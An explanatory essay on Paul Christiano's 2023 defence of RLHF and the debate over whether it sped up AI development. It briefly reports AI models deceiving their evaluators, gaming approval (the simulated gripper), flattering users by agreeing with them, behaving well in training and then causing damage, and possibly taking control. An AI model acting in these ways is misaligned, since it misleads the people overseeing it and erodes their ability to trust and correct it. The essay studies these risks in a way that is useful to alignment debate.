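Christiano published his assessment on 25 January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, when some people in the safety community were arguing that RLHF had done more harm than good. He defended the work but warned against assuming that any progress in RLHF is progress in alignment. He had expected simple versions of the approach to have problems and perhaps fail completely, because people find it hard to evaluate the consequences of complicated actions, and because a system might behave well in training and then do serious damage before anyone could react.

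He still thought building the simple version was valuable. Most researchers won't work on a speculative flaw in a method that nobody has implemented, and with a working system they can test their predictions about how it will fail. More ambitious proposals, such as recursive reward modelling and debate, need the same machinery. In debate, AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge a question too hard to answer alone.

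Christiano replied to four objections. The first was that RLHF makes AI more useful and profitable, and so brings dangerous systems closer. He answered that RLHF had little effect on profits at the time, because training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. Another was that RLHF hides problems by training away their symptoms. He replied that researchers can still train models without RLHF, and that RLHF makes it easier to produce realistic examples of failure, including models that mislead the people evaluating them.

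Christiano was less certain about the objection that RLHF is more dangerous than imitation at the same level of usefulness. He thought this was probably false but said the question needed experiments. The last objection was that no method based on human evaluation can work for very capable systems. He accepted that this would be a powerful argument if true, since most of the benefits he claimed would then disappear. But he thought the existing arguments made deceptive AI plausible without showing that it was close to certain.

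The dispute in the comments was mainly about the first objection. Habryka thought that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT affected the industry as much as about $10 billion of additional investment in AI capabilities would have. Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded mostly because OpenAI had trained it to talk directly to users and made it easy to try, and because the public hadn't noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3. He thought that training on good example dialogues instead of RLHF would have had a very similar effect.

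OpenAI had released two models that allowed a rough comparison. It had trained text-davinci-002 on example answers and on outputs that reviewers had rated highly, and text-davinci-003 with RLHF. Christiano had seen tests in which text-davinci-003 did only modestly better. Other commenters objected that OpenAI might have used different data for the two models, and that tests on ordinary tasks are weak evidence of how a model behaves when users try to provoke it.

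A few weeks later, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, became notorious for hostile replies. Habryka took this as evidence that a chatbot without RLHF was not commercially viable, though he was relying on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained Sydney. Another commenter thought Microsoft had trained it badly, because Sydney repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not.

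Lambert's later judgment is closer to Habryka's. He credits RLHF with enabling ChatGPT's success and writes that imitation repeatedly failed to replace it as research progressed. InstructGPT's results partly support both sides, since example answers and reinforcement learning each improved the model.

Christiano's and Habryka's estimates of the effect, which no data could confirm, were closer than their first exchanges suggested. Habryka put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so his $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano was willing to accept that figure. He estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed artificial general intelligence (AI that can do nearly everything people can) by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he expected the new money to go more directly into building such systems. Christiano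 guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

Another commenter argued that Christiano's work made no difference if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm by advancing capabilities if they wouldn't have. Christiano replied that doing something sooner and in a different way matters, and that one has to weigh harms against benefits instead of treating any harm as decisive. The commenter did identify an awkward consequence of giving safety researchers credit for RLHF, since the more it owed to them, the more responsible they are for its commercial effects.

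In the interview with Patel later that year, Christiano agreed that alignment techniques serve many purposes, because an AI that does what its developers want is more useful to everyone, including authoritarian governments. He guessed that the attention ChatGPT attracted had done harm on balance by speeding up AI, though he wasn't sure. He still thought alignment work reduced the risk of AI taking control more than enough to justify the acceleration.

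Other critics doubt that RLHF makes systems safe at all. *Compendium of problems with RLHF*, a list on the EA Forum, includes the objection that the method rewards whatever leads people to press the approve button, even deception. Its example is the simulated gripper that OpenAI itself reported in 2017. The list also mentions evidence that larger models trained with RLHF flatter users by agreeing with them.

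These failures cast doubt on the claim in TIME's profile that alignment researchers no longer worry about an AI carrying out a badly worded goal too literally, as in the story of King Midas. With RLHF, nobody has to put the goal into words, but a system can still pursue approval too literally.

Some technical researchers use "safety" in a narrower sense that ordinary RLHF doesn't satisfy. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* objects that most work on preferences has not considered safety while the policy is learning. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* builds on Safe RLHF, a 2023 method that aims to make a language model both helpful and safe. In this approach, the agent must maximise its reward while keeping a separate measure of harm below a fixed limit.

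Christiano developed RLHF early so that researchers could move on to debate and similar methods, which he expected to give interesting results with one of the smaller versions of GPT-3. Those methods turned out to need models about a hundred times larger. For him, the most compelling argument against his work was that safety researchers could therefore have left RLHF to others and spent those years on approaches that worked with smaller models.
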